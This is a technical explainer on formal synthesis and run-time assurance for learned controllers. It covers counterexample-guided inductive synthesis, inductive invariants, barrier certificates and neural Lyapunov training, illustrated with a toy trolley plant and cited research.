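# Formal inductive synthesis and run-time assurance for AI-based controllers

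## What problem do synthesis and run-time assurance solve?

Formal inductive synthesis and run-time assurance are two ways of making a machine safe when a learned program controls it. In synthesis, an algorithm searches for a controller before the machine runs, learning from examples and failures until it finds one that meets a mathematical specification. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the machine's state during operation and takes control away from an unproved program before the machine becomes unsafe. Both belong to formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and proves how hardware and software behave. They are mainly used in robots, aircraft and cars, where a neural network may control the machine well but be very hard to prove anything about.

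### The closed loop and the verification question

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. A controller, or policy, is a rule that maps the observed state of the plant to a control action. Everything else that acts on the plant (wind, other traffic, friction that nobody measured) makes up its environment, and the environment model is the assumed description of all that. Plant, controller and environment form a closed loop, because each action changes the state from which the controller computes the next one. For a neural network N and a plant P, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as two equations:

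u_k = N(x_{k−1}) and x_k = P(x_{k−1}, u_k)

Here x is the state and u the control action.

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such a network. The designer writes a reward function that scores each step. The learner tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is the average total reward over a run. As *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) points out, this approach is most attractive when the desired behaviour is hard to program by hand but easy to score, and it gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller.

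In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), a guarantee starts from three inputs: a model of the system S, a model of the environment E, and a property Φ. The property Φ is the specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. A verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ when running in E. It answers yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample, which is a concrete run that violates Φ. Safety specifications generally take the form used in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026): from every initial state, and under every sequence of external inputs, the system never enters a given set of unsafe states.

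### Why a high score does not answer it

A safety requirement must hold on every run, but return is an average over runs. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart return and safety can be in CartPole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. A run becomes unsafe when the pole tilts by more than about 12 degrees or the cart leaves its stretch of track, and the controller earns reward for every step until then. The reward therefore matches the safety requirement, which makes CartPole about as favourable a case as possible for using return as a measure of safety.

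König and colleagues picked six decision-tree policies with an average return of at least 490 out of 500 and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps. None passed, and for one the proof reached only 27 steps. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because the verifier works with slightly enlarged sets of states, which makes its "safe" verdicts proofs but can make it label a safe policy unsafe. For two of the six, though, they found actual runs that failed before step 200. One of the two failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so an evaluation over 1,000 runs would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure.

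König and colleagues explain that the many good runs in an average hide the few bad starts. This explanation does not depend on using decision trees, although their example uses them rather than neural networks, and CartPole is a very small problem.

Neither more sampling nor a reward penalty for unsafe states is a sufficient remedy. More sampling helps only with failures that are common under the sampling distribution, which depends partly on the policy itself. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so small errors can compound over a long run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three objections to penalties: a violation may be rare but catastrophic, it may be intolerable even during training, and it may not translate into a smooth penalty.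 A learner trained with a penalty also still maximises an expectation, which even a catastrophic outcome barely changes if its probability is small enough.

### A toy plant

A plant with one state variable is enough to show what a proof involves. Let

next x = x + u + d, with |d| ≤ 1 and safe states |x| ≤ 4.

In a simple example, a trolley moves along a short rail, where x is its distance from the middle, u is the motor's push and d is the push from a gust of wind. The environment model consists only of the bound |d| ≤ 1, so any gust within that bound, including the worst one, may come at any time.

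The first example is a controller that does nothing (u = 0), starting from x = 0. It never pushes the trolley the wrong way, so a check of its individual decisions would find no fault. Many of the mature tools for neural networks perform such checks, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise, but these checks don't cover what happens after each decision. The controller also does well in random tests. If the gusts are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, only about one five-step run in 1,920 ends outside the safe states. But five gusts of 1 in a row would move the trolley to x = 5, which is outside them.

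Calculating reachable sets reveals this failure at once. The reachable set contains all states the system can reach from given states within a given time. A verifier builds it step by step, applying the controller and plant to every state in the current set and allowing every disturbance. With the idle controller, the trolley can be anywhere in [−1, 1] after one step, in [−2, 2] after two, and in [−5, 5] after five, which extends beyond the limits.

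Now let u = −0.5x, so that the motor pushes the trolley halfway back to the middle at each step. The next state is 0.5x + d. If the trolley starts anywhere in [−4, 4], it is in [−3, 3] after one step, then in [−2.5, 2.5], then in [−2.25, 2.25], and the interval keeps shrinking toward [−2, 2].

These intervals can be computed exactly because the problem has only one dimension. With more variables and a more complicated controller, the verifier has to enclose the true set in boxes or similar shapes, and the number of shapes grows as the controller's decision boundaries split them. On CartPole, which has four state variables, König and colleagues' own method ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. A proof by reachable sets also covers only the steps computed. All six CartPole policies were safe for the first 10 steps, the horizon that an earlier group had verified for policies of this kind, but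 this did not guarantee safety in later steps.

### Inductive invariants

Proving that a system stays safe for all time requires an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that includes every initial state and no unsafe state. The system must also be unable to leave the set once it enters. Since the system starts in the set and every step from a state in the set ends in the set, it follows by induction that the system never reaches an unsafe state.

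For the toy plant with u = −0.5x, the safe set [−4, 4] is itself such a set. Whenever |x| ≤ 4 and |d| ≤ 1,

|0.5x + d| ≤ 0.5 · 4 + 1 = 3,

and 3 is less than 4. One line of arithmetic covers infinitely many runs of unlimited length.

But a set of safe states need not be invariant. The basic reason, according to *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, is that a state can be safe while no available action keeps the next state safe. For example, a car one metre from a wall at full speed has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Invariance can also fail because of the controller. Suppose the trolley's motor applies u = −0.5x only while |x| ≤ 3 and cuts out beyond that. A gust of 1 then moves the trolley from 3.5 to 4.5, so [−4, 4] is no longer invariant. The smaller set [−3, 3] still is, since |0.5x + d| ≤ 2.5 there, and a trolley that starts in it remains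 safe forever. Every state this trolley can reach satisfies |x| ≤ 4, but a direct proof of that property by induction fails. According to Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, this happens often, and the usual response is to strengthen the property until the induction succeeds. Much of the work in proving a controller safe is finding the right smaller set.

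### Barrier certificates

In many dimensions it is awkward to search for a set directly, and easier to search for a function that describes one. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed a function of the state whose zero level set separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that starts in the initial set. Such a function B is a barrier certificate. For a plant that moves in discrete steps it has to meet three conditions:

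- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next x) ≤ 0, whatever the disturbance.

The region where B is non-positive is then an inductive invariant, so finding B proves safety. For the toy plant, B(x) = |x| − 4 works, because if B(x) ≤ 0, the next state lies within 3 of the middle, where B is at most −1. If the controller has not been fixed yet, a weaker third condition is enough, requiring only that each state with B(x) ≤ 0 has some action that keeps B non-positive. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) uses this condition for plants without a disturbance. Finding such a function proves that a safe controller exists and narrows down which actions it may take.

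The practical attraction is that nobody has to compute reachable sets, as the later *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* emphasises. Nor does the method give anything away in principle. Alavi and colleagues note that a certificate exists if and only if the system is safe. (One direction is the induction above. For the other, let B be −1 on all states that the system can ever reach and 1 everywhere else.)

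The usual way to find a certificate is to fix a template, such as polynomials of a certain degree or a neural network of a certain size, and search for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. An example from Oumer and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the template. Their system is next x = 0.5x + 0.05w, where w is standard Gaussian noise. Because the noise is unbounded, the certificate can only give a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. The system starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe states lie between 1.6 and 1.9. The first step takes the state past the unsafe states to about 1.0 to 1.15, and landing in them would require noise about nine standard deviations from the mean. Yet the proven lower bound was only 0.6% with polynomials of degree three, 10.8% with degree six, and 38.9% with degree ten. A failed search for a certificate is therefore weak evidence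 that a system is unsafe.

### The Verified AI programme

The idea of combining these tools for learned systems owes much to Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry at Berkeley, who define Verified AI as the goal of building AI-based systems that provably meet mathematically specified requirements. The first version of their paper, from July 2016, covers formal inductive synthesis in two lines, as an emerging topic. In a later revision, they devote a section to it and to the question of how to connect design-time work with run-time measures, and they call correct-by-construction design "perhaps the toughest challenge of all". *Communications of the ACM* published a further revision, "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence", in July 2022.

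The later versions describe three ways to build such systems. Seshia and colleagues define the first, formal inductive synthesis, as "the synthesis from examples of programs that satisfy formal specifications". A learner proposes candidates, and an oracle, such as a verifier or a simulator, answers its queries. In the best-known arrangement, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), the answers are counterexamples. The second, safe learning, computes a safe region in advance and lets a learning algorithm tune the controller within that region. The third is run-time assurance. Their standard example is Simplex, an architecture that pairs a complex, error-prone module with a formally verified backup.

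Seshia and colleagues give two reasons for having a backup even if synthesis can deliver a proved controller, and both have held up well.

One problem is that verification is undecidable in most instances, meaning no algorithm can answer the yes-or-no question correctly in every case. Schilling and Zimmermann have since proved this for neural controllers in a very simple setting. The plant's next state is just the control action, there is a single initial state, and the network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Run in a loop, such a network can simulate a two-counter machine, an abstract computer for which no algorithm can decide in every case whether it halts. A general method for deciding which states the loop reaches would also decide whether the machine halts, so no such method exists. Many individual controllers can still be verified, including the trolley's, but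 a designer who trains a large network and then tries to verify it has no guarantee of getting an answer.

The other reason is that the environment is hard to model. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list the variables that matter, let alone bound them. A model that lets other cars do anything physically possible makes the verifier report collisions that would never happen, but a proof based on a more restrictive model may not cover what the car meets on the road. The trolley has the same problem. With u = −0.5x, the set [−4, 4] stays invariant for gusts up to 2, twice what the model assumes. A gust of 2.5 at x = 4 moves the trolley to 4.5, outside the set, and the proof no longer applies. From these two difficulties, Seshia and colleagues conclude that correct-by-construction synthesis will be "difficult, if not impossible" in many settings, such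 as autonomous driving, and that designers should combine proof at design time with monitoring and recovery at run time.

Researchers still take this view. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon et al., 2026), a research agenda that grew out of a programme at the 2026 AAAI conference, lists run-time assurance as one of three main directions. The other two are scenario-based testing and compositional verification (proving a system part by part).

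A system with run-time assurance has three parts, and synthesis can produce any of them: an advanced controller, which performs well but has no safety proof; a safe controller, which is simpler and usually slower and keeps the plant within an invariant set; and a decision module, which monitors the state and determines which controller acts. If synthesis yields a main controller that is proved safe, the system relies less on the safe controller. If the main controller is too large to prove, synthesis can still supply the safe controller or the decision module, and run-time assurance covers the unproved controller. In the toy plant, a neural network could choose u to save energy, with u = −0.5x as the safe controller. The network would then need no proof, but the safe controller and the decision module would, and that proof would still assume |d| ≤ 1.

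## How does synthesis from counterexamples work, and when does it stop?

Someone had to choose the number 0.5 before anyone could prove that u = −0.5x keeps the trolley safe. A person can do this on paper with one unknown number and one state variable, but a controller for a real machine may have hundreds of unknowns, too many to choose by hand.

### The definition

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) defines the synthesis problem in terms of behaviour. An example is one piece of behaviour, such as a program's input together with its output. A concept is a set of examples, so a program counts as the set of all behaviours it can produce. The concept class contains every candidate the search may consider, and the specification is the subset of correct candidates. The oracle interface lists the kinds of query the learner may send and the kind of response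 each gets. The learner is given only the class and the oracle interface, and must find a concept in the class that satisfies the specification. It can learn about correctness only from the oracle's responses.

For the trolley, the class could contain the controllers u = −kx, one for each value of the gain k. Each example then consists of a state, a gust and the next state. A gain is correct if it makes [−4, 4] invariant.

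Jha and Seshia list seven types of query. In a membership query, the learner submits one example and the oracle classifies it as allowed or forbidden. In a counterexample query, the learner submits a candidate, and the oracle returns an example on which the candidate fails, or nothing if it can't find one. A correctness query works the same way, except that the oracle returns nothing only if it has proved the candidate correct. A falsifier, which searches simulations for violations, can answer only counterexample queries, so synthesis that relies on one doesn't end in a proof.

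Any procedure that pairs a learner with an oracle of this kind is an instance of what Jha and Seshia call oracle-guided inductive synthesis. They see four differences from ordinary machine learning:

- The candidates are general programs or automata, whereas machine learning usually works with specialised classes such as decision trees, half-spaces or neural networks of a set form.
- The learner usually runs on a general-purpose solver. Machine learning has algorithms made for each class.
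- The result has to be exact, which means that it fits every example and satisfies the specification. Ordinary learning tolerates noisy data and some errors, and minimises a cost.
- The learner relies on an oracle, and designing that oracle is part of the solution. Ordinary learning mostly draws its examples from a fixed collection, and where it does use an oracle, the oracle is a given.

*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025) uses a reinforcement learning algorithm rather than a solver as the learner. Its verifier works from sampled behaviour, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and confidence. Such work still differs from ordinary training because it uses an oracle.

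### From program sketches to the CEGIS loop

Written out, the task has two halves:

there exists a candidate c such that, for all inputs x, c behaves correctly on x.

The order of "there exists" and "for all" matters because one controller has to work in every state. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a Boolean formula true, can handle "there exists" on its own but not with a "for all" nested inside it.

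In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, got around this while building a tool for programmers. The programmer writes a sketch, which is a program with holes in the difficult places, and a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. The tool fills the holes so that both programs give the same output on every input. One of their examples has to mark the rightmost 0 in a binary word, turning 10100111 into 00001000. A programmer may remember that the trick involves adding something to x, inverting the bits and combining the results, but not the details. The sketch is then

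~(x + ??) & (x + ??)

where ~ inverts every bit, & keeps the bits that are 1 on both sides, and each ?? is a hole. The tool fills the holes with 0 and 1.

It does so by alternating between the two halves of the formula:

1. The learner looks for a c that is correct on every input collected so far, which at the start is one random input. If there is none, nothing can complete the sketch and the loop stops.
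2. The verifier looks for an input on which this c fails. If there is none, c is correct on all inputs and the loop stops with a solution.
3. Otherwise the failing input joins the collection, and the learner tries again.

This is the CEGIS loop in its original form. The learner only has to find a candidate that works on a short list of inputs, and the verifier only has to check one fixed candidate, so a SAT solver can do either job. Together they solve a problem that complexity theorists believe is harder than any a single SAT call can express. The loop works for proofs as well as programs. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), the learner fits a certificate on a finite set of points, and each counterexample adds a point.

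For programs with m input bits, the loop must end after at most 2^m counterexamples, because each input can turn up only once. That bound is too large to be useful when m is 64, but CEGIS is practical because it usually needs far fewer. Solar-Lezama and colleagues synthesised a routine that reverses the order of 64 bits, with 522 unknown bits in its holes, in 59 rounds. In their benchmarks, the number of rounds grew roughly in line with the number of unknown bits, not with the number of possible inputs. Solar-Lezama (2012) reports in *Program sketching* that a sketch of the AES cipher needed about 600 candidates to determine more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each.

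Solar-Lezama explains this with the "bounded observation hypothesis" that, for most sketches, a few inputs cover the common case and all the awkward ones, so a candidate that handles these inputs handles every input. For a routine that removes an item from a linked list, the awkward cases are the first item, the last item and a list with only one item. The overview of the University of Washington's *Program Synthesis* project estimates that one input eliminates about 90% of the incorrect candidates. If each further input eliminated the same share of those remaining, about 20 inputs would be enough for 2^64 candidates.

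The hypothesis is empirical, and whether it holds depends heavily on how the program's shape is restricted. A sketch that computes the sum of two 4-bit numbers by looking it up in an empty table violates it. Each input constrains only one table entry, and CEGIS went through all 256 inputs. By contrast, a formula with two holes has few ways of being right on some inputs and wrong on the rest. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) turned synthesis with a restricted program shape into a general problem format, in which the user supplies a logical specification and a template for the allowed programs. For the trolley, the rule u = −kx is such a template.

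Synthesis that finishes in a few rounds can still take a lot of computation. Solar-Lezama and colleagues needed only 21 rounds to synthesize a program that counts the 1s in a 16-bit word, but on their 1.3 GHz computer the learner took 1,017 seconds and the verifier about two. Every counterexample adds constraints that the learner has to satisfy together with all the earlier ones, so its problem grows while the verifier's stays the same size.

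### Choosing the trolley's gain

With u = −kx, the trolley's next state is (1 − k)x + d. The requirement that [−4, 4] is invariant becomes

there exists a k such that, for all |x| ≤ 4 and |d| ≤ 1, |(1 − k)x + d| ≤ 4.

Suppose the learner starts with k = 0, the idle controller.

| Candidate | Counterexample | Next state | Gains still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | x = 4, d = 1 | 5 | 0.25 to 2.25 |
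| k = 2 | x = 4, d = −1 | −5 | 0.25 to 1.75 |
| k = 1 | none | between −1 and 1 | |

The first counterexample rules out other gains besides k = 0. Any correct gain has to handle the same state and gust, so |4(1 − k) + 1| ≤ 4, which means that k lies between 0.25 and 2.25. The learner picks 2 from this range, but this makes the motor push too hard. From x = 4 the trolley would go to −4, and a gust of −1 takes it to −5. This case adds the inequality |4(1 − k) − 1| ≤ 4, which narrows the range to 0.25 to 1.75. With k = 1 the motor cancels x entirely, so the next state is just d, and the verifier finds no violation.

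The gains from 0.25 to 1.75 are exactly the correct ones. Two of the infinitely many pairs of numbers were enough to find them, as expected under the bounded observation hypothesis. But the learner can't establish from those two pairs that the gains are correct, so the proof comes entirely from the final check.

Replacing that check with random sampling would lose the proof and could miss rare failures, as in CartPole. A gain of 0.2 is slightly too weak, but 100 uniformly random pairs of state and gust would miss the problem about 73% of the time. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) makes this point about a loop in which a language model proposes programs, random samples supply the counterexamples, and more rounds cannot make up for the missing verifier.

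### Does the kind of counterexample matter?

The trolley's search ended after three rounds, but the loop is not guaranteed to end. If there are infinitely many candidates, each counterexample can remove some and still leave infinitely many.

Jha and Seshia study synthesis from counterexamples for very general classes of programs. They represent each behaviour by a natural number, with larger numbers for longer runs, for example, and a program by the set of its behaviours. The learner receives counterexamples to its candidates and also a stream of positive examples, which eventually includes every behaviour of the correct program. A method succeeds on a class if, whichever program in it is correct, the learner settles on that program after finitely many steps. The learner need not recognise that it has settled, so a positive result does not guarantee that an engineer running the loop can tell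 when it has finished. A negative result rules out this stronger guarantee as well.

Within this model, Jha and Seshia compare a verifier that returns the smallest possible counterexample with one that returns an arbitrary counterexample. They prove that the learner can handle the same classes with either, because it can work out the minimal counterexample for itself. Suppose the verifier returns 50. The learner goes through the candidate's behaviours below 50 in increasing order and submits each one as a tiny program with only that behaviour. The first one that the verifier rejects is the minimal counterexample, and if it rejects none, 50 is the minimal counterexample. This takes at most 50 extra queries and almost no memory, so the result holds whether or not the learner's memory has a limit. The argument assumes that the verifier will check made-up programs of this kind, and the result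 concerns what is possible in principle, not how fast the search runs.

Limiting the verifier to small counterexamples does make a difference, because it can leave the learner unable to identify the correct program. Engineers often simulate a design for only as long as the longest run they know to be good. In the model, this is a verifier that returns a counterexample only if it is smaller than some positive example already seen. In an example adapted from Jha and Seshia, the class contains, for every number i, a program with the behaviours 0 to i, and also one program that has every number as a behaviour. If the correct program's behaviours stop at 7, every forbidden behaviour is larger than every allowed one, so the limited verifier never returns anything. The learner cannot tell whether the behaviours stop at 7 or the stream of examples hasn't reached 8 yet. An unrestricted verifier settles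 the question with one counterexample to the program that has every number as a behaviour.

A learner with unlimited memory can ignore any large counterexamples that an unrestricted verifier returns. It therefore never gains from limiting the verifier, and the limited verifier is strictly weaker.

With bounded memory, Jha and Seshia find that neither verifier is stronger than the other. The restricted verifier can sometimes help because its responses depend on past examples, so they contain information that the learner has had to discard. The learner can submit a number it knows is forbidden. If the verifier returns that number as a counterexample, some earlier positive example must have been larger. By trying larger and larger forbidden numbers, the learner finds out how large its past examples were, and it can then retest every number below that limit. This advantage seems fragile because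 it depends on which queries the model permits. A learner that could keep testing single numbers against an unrestricted verifier indefinitely would eventually recover the same information.

*Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghosh, 2019) considers a learner that keeps only the latest counterexample, which stops its optimisation problem from growing each round. Such a learner can cycle through the same few counterexamples indefinitely. The trolley's search would do this too. After k = 0 fails, the possible gains are 0.25 to 2.25, and the learner tries 2. If it then forgets the first counterexample, the second alone leaves −0.25 to 1.75, which includes 0 again.

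### How many counterexamples does a finite class need?

The loop must end if the class of candidates is finite and every response eliminates at least one of them. Designers can use this by keeping the problem finite. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* divides the state space into finitely many regions, allows finitely many actions and checks a finite number of steps. Each repair adds a constraint that the previous controller violated, so the set of remaining controllers shrinks.

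Jha and Seshia prove that solving a finite synthesis problem with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Their proof uses the minimum set cover problem, which is to choose as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain every element. Each potential counterexample corresponds to the set of wrong candidates it eliminates, so finding the shortest list of counterexamples that leaves only the correct program means covering all the wrong candidates with as few sets as possible.

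In the worst case, the loop needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension of the class of candidate programs. Goldman and Kearns introduced this measure, which is the number of examples a teacher needs to single out the hardest-to-teach concept in a class. The teacher knows the correct concept, here a program, and picks the best examples, so an oracle that responds to a learner's guesses cannot do better across the whole class.

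The addition table illustrates the bound. A teacher would have to reveal all 256 entries, because any entry left out could have a different value, and CEGIS also used 256 inputs. Some classes require the theoretical maximum number of examples, which is one less than the number of programs. One such class contains a login program for each possible password, which accepts only that password, and one program that rejects everything. To show that the program that rejects everything is the correct one, a teacher has to go through every password. Jha and Seshia conclude that a strong general bound is unlikely without restrictions on the class, which is another reason the template matters so much.

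The lower bound applies when only one concept is correct. Control problems are usually easier because many controllers are safe and the learner only has to find one. In the trolley example, the class was infinite, but two counterexamples were enough because infinitely many gains are correct.

### Continuous parameters and central candidates

With real-valued gains, the search can go on forever even when every counterexample is valid and a whole interval of gains is correct. This can't happen with a finite class. Suppose the learner always proposes the smallest remaining gain, starting with k = 0, and the verifier returns counterexamples that rule out little. The state x = 3.33 with a gust of 1 is a counterexample to k = 0, because the trolley ends up at 4.33, but it rules out only gains below about 0.1. The learner then proposes 0.1, and a counterexample near x = 3.53 raises the lower limit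 to 0.15. If the increases keep halving, the candidates are 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on. They approach 0.2 and never reach the correct gains, which begin at 0.25.

Proposing the midpoint of the remaining interval avoids this. Suppose k starts between 0 and 4, so the first candidate is 2. If 2 fails, any counterexample leaves an interval of gains that excludes 2, so at least half of the original interval is gone. Counterexamples never remove correct gains, and these occupy an interval of width 1.5. Two failed midpoints would leave an interval of width 1 or less, which is too narrow to contain the correct gains, so if the first midpoint fails, the second must be correct.

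Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, extend this idea to many parameters. They look for a control Lyapunov function V. This function is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and at every other state some control action can make it decrease. A controller that always picks such an action brings the plant to the target. If the region where V is below some level lies inside the safe set, that region is also an inductive invariant. They write V as a weighted sum of r fixed functions, such as x₁² and x₁x₂, and search for the r weights.

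The condition on V has an extra layer, because there must be weights such that, for every state, there is an action that works. To remove the innermost "there is", the method uses a third component, the demonstrator, which is an existing controller that seems to work but that nobody has proved correct. When the verifier finds a state where V fails, the demonstrator supplies an action for that state. With the state and action fixed, the conditions on V become two linear inequalities in the weights. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities so far form a polytope, a flat-sided body in r dimensions, and each counterexample removes part of it.

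How much of the polytope a counterexample removes depends on where the candidate was. The remaining weights form a convex set that excludes the failed candidate, so there is a plane through the candidate with all of them on one side. Cutting along that plane may remove almost nothing if the candidate was near a corner, but must remove a substantial part if it was near the centre. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan therefore place each candidate at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the polytope. A theorem of Tarasov and colleagues then guarantees that each counterexample removes at least 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of weights. Using the centre of gravity instead would remove at least 36% for any number of weights, but finding it takes a great deal of computation.

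Removing a fixed share of the volume each round shrinks it exponentially but never to zero, so the loop also needs a stopping rule. The simplest is to stop without a solution once the volume falls below a small threshold, which limits the number of rounds to the order of r². But the volume of a polytope is hard to compute, so the preferred measure is the volume of the inscribed ellipsoid, which shrinks by at least a ninth per round. The loop then stops when the ellipsoid has less volume than a ball of radius δ, and the maximum number of rounds is proportional to r. For ten weights between −100 and 100 and δ = 0.001, the maximum is about 980 rounds.

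Choosing better counterexamples also helps in practice. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan saw significantly fewer rounds when their verifier looked for the state with the largest violation instead of any violation, but they could not prove a better limit on their number. *Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems* (2023) proves termination using the distance between counterexamples. Each counterexample is a possible version of the plant and has to lie a minimum distance outside the region that the earlier ones span, so the sequence cannot be infinite.

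One of Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's test cases is a cart on a spring with a weighted arm inside, and the controller has to bring the cart to rest by turning the arm. The demonstrator was a controller that plans 30 steps ahead and solves a new optimisation problem at every step. It had worked in hundreds of simulations, but it was slow and had no proof. The loop found a V with ten terms, from which a simple formula gives the control action. The resulting controller needs less computation than the demonstrator and has a guarantee. The guarantee covers only a close approximation of the plant, in which a cubic polynomial replaces the sine of the arm's angle.

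### Three ways to end without a controller

When synthesis produces nothing, the remedy depends on the reason, and the reason isn't always obvious.

The class may contain no solution. Suppose the designer had allowed only gains up to 0.2. The counterexample x = 4, d = 1 requires a gain of at least 0.25, so no candidates remain and the loop stops at once. This proves only that the template contains no solution. A motor that always pushes toward the middle with a force of 1 would keep the trolley inside [−4, 4], but no gain up to 0.2 can describe it. As with the polynomial certificates of Oumer and colleagues, the remedy is a richer template.

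Under the stopping rule of Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, failure shows only that no weighted sum of the chosen functions agrees with the demonstrator's actions and still agrees when the weights change by up to δ. A valid V may still exist that needs other functions, other actions or very precise weights. A faulty demonstrator can therefore make the search fail, but it can't make the loop return an invalid V, because the verifier doesn't depend on the demonstrator.

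An endless search is harder to diagnose because it looks like a slow one. It can happen when solutions exist but the search never reaches them, as with the trolley, or when there are no solutions. Solar-Lezama gives a sketch with a single hole for a whole number whose binary digits must alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The sketch has no solution, because no whole number has infinitely many 1s. But for any finite list of these digits, some whole number matches, so the learner always has another candidate to propose. Limiting the size of the number makes the search end with a proof that no candidate works.

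The third possibility is that the verifier cannot decide whether a candidate is correct. This never happens for the trolley, because the worst case is always at one of the four combinations of x = ±4 and d = ±1, so checking those is enough. For a polynomial plant and a polynomial V, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan note that the check is decidable but NP-hard. If the functions include sines or exponentials, the check is undecidable in general. The reachability question for neural controllers that Schilling and Zimmermann studied is also undecidable in general. Solvers that allow a small numerical error can give approximate answers, but Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan found them too slow for all but small problems.

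The verifier uses a relaxed version of the check, which drops some of the constraints that make the exact problem hard. If a candidate function V passes the relaxed check, it is valid. If V fails, the counterexample may not correspond to any state of the plant, and V may still be valid. The loop still stops because it discards V whether or not the counterexample is real, but a result of "no solution" then rules out only functions that the relaxed check can confirm. The template may still contain a valid function that the verifier is too weak to confirm.

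## How can a neural controller be trained together with a proof of safety?

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan had to find only ten weights for their cart because they had already chosen the functions that the weights multiply. Neural networks make that choice unnecessary. One network computes the control action, another computes a certificate (the function whose properties prove the controller safe), and a training algorithm adjusts both until a verifier accepts the pair. However, the search is no longer guaranteed to end, because the conditions are not linear in the weights and so the remaining candidates don't form a polytope with a centre.

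In joint training, every violation that the verifier finds can be used to change the controller as well as the certificate. Training the controller first and looking for a certificate afterwards would be simpler, but *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) points out that trained controllers are often not safe enough, and that a failed attempt to certify one doesn't clearly show how to improve it.

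### Lyapunov functions

Most work on joint training proves stability, which means that the plant settles at a target state. The certificate is then a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. If the target is x = 0, the conditions are:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x in the region;
- V(next x) < V(x) for every other state x in the region.

V has to decrease under the action that the trained controller picks, whereas a control Lyapunov function only has to decrease under some available action. For a continuous-time plant, the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0, where f(x) is the velocity of the state under the controller and the product is the rate at which V changes.

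For the trolley with u = −0.5x and no gusts, V(x) = |x| works because each step halves the distance to the middle. With gusts of up to 1, V is guaranteed to decrease only where |x| > 2, so we can prove that the trolley approaches [−2, 2], but not that it comes to rest. Most of the stability results below assume no disturbance.

Stability doesn't imply safety. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) stresses that the plant may move a long way from the target before it returns. But if the conditions hold wherever V(x) < c, those states form an inductive invariant, as with a control Lyapunov function. If none of them is unsafe, every run that starts there is safe and ends at the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the plant reaches the target, and researchers usually compare methods by how much of it each one certifies.

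### Training on violations

Chang and colleagues turn the conditions into a training loss, which they call the Lyapunov risk:

loss = average over sampled x of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x))] + V(0)²

Here V̇(x) is the rate of change of V. Each term is zero where its condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters of V and of the controller together. A barrier certificate B is trained the same way, with a loss that penalises positive values at sampled initial states, non-positive values at sampled unsafe states, and any step from B(x) ≤ 0 to B(next x) > 0. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* treats both as cases of one pattern, in which a proof rule lists the conditions and the certificate is any function that meets them.

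The designer can build some of the Lyapunov conditions into the network. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai et al., 2024) defines V(x) as |φ(x) − φ(0)|, where φ is a neural network, plus a term that is positive everywhere except at 0, where it is zero. V(0) = 0 and V is positive elsewhere for any choice of weights, so only the condition that V decreases as the system runs remains to be learned and checked.

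Starting both networks from random weights often fails, because a random controller makes the plant unstable, so no V can fall. Chang and colleagues start from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard linear controller for a linearised version of the plant. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the controller to imitate an LQR, then fit V to it, and only then train the two together. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues argue that such starting points keep the certified regions small and make the methods hard to apply to new plants. They train on states inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and enlarge the training area whenever simulated runs that reach the target pass outside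 it. Their regions were 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods.

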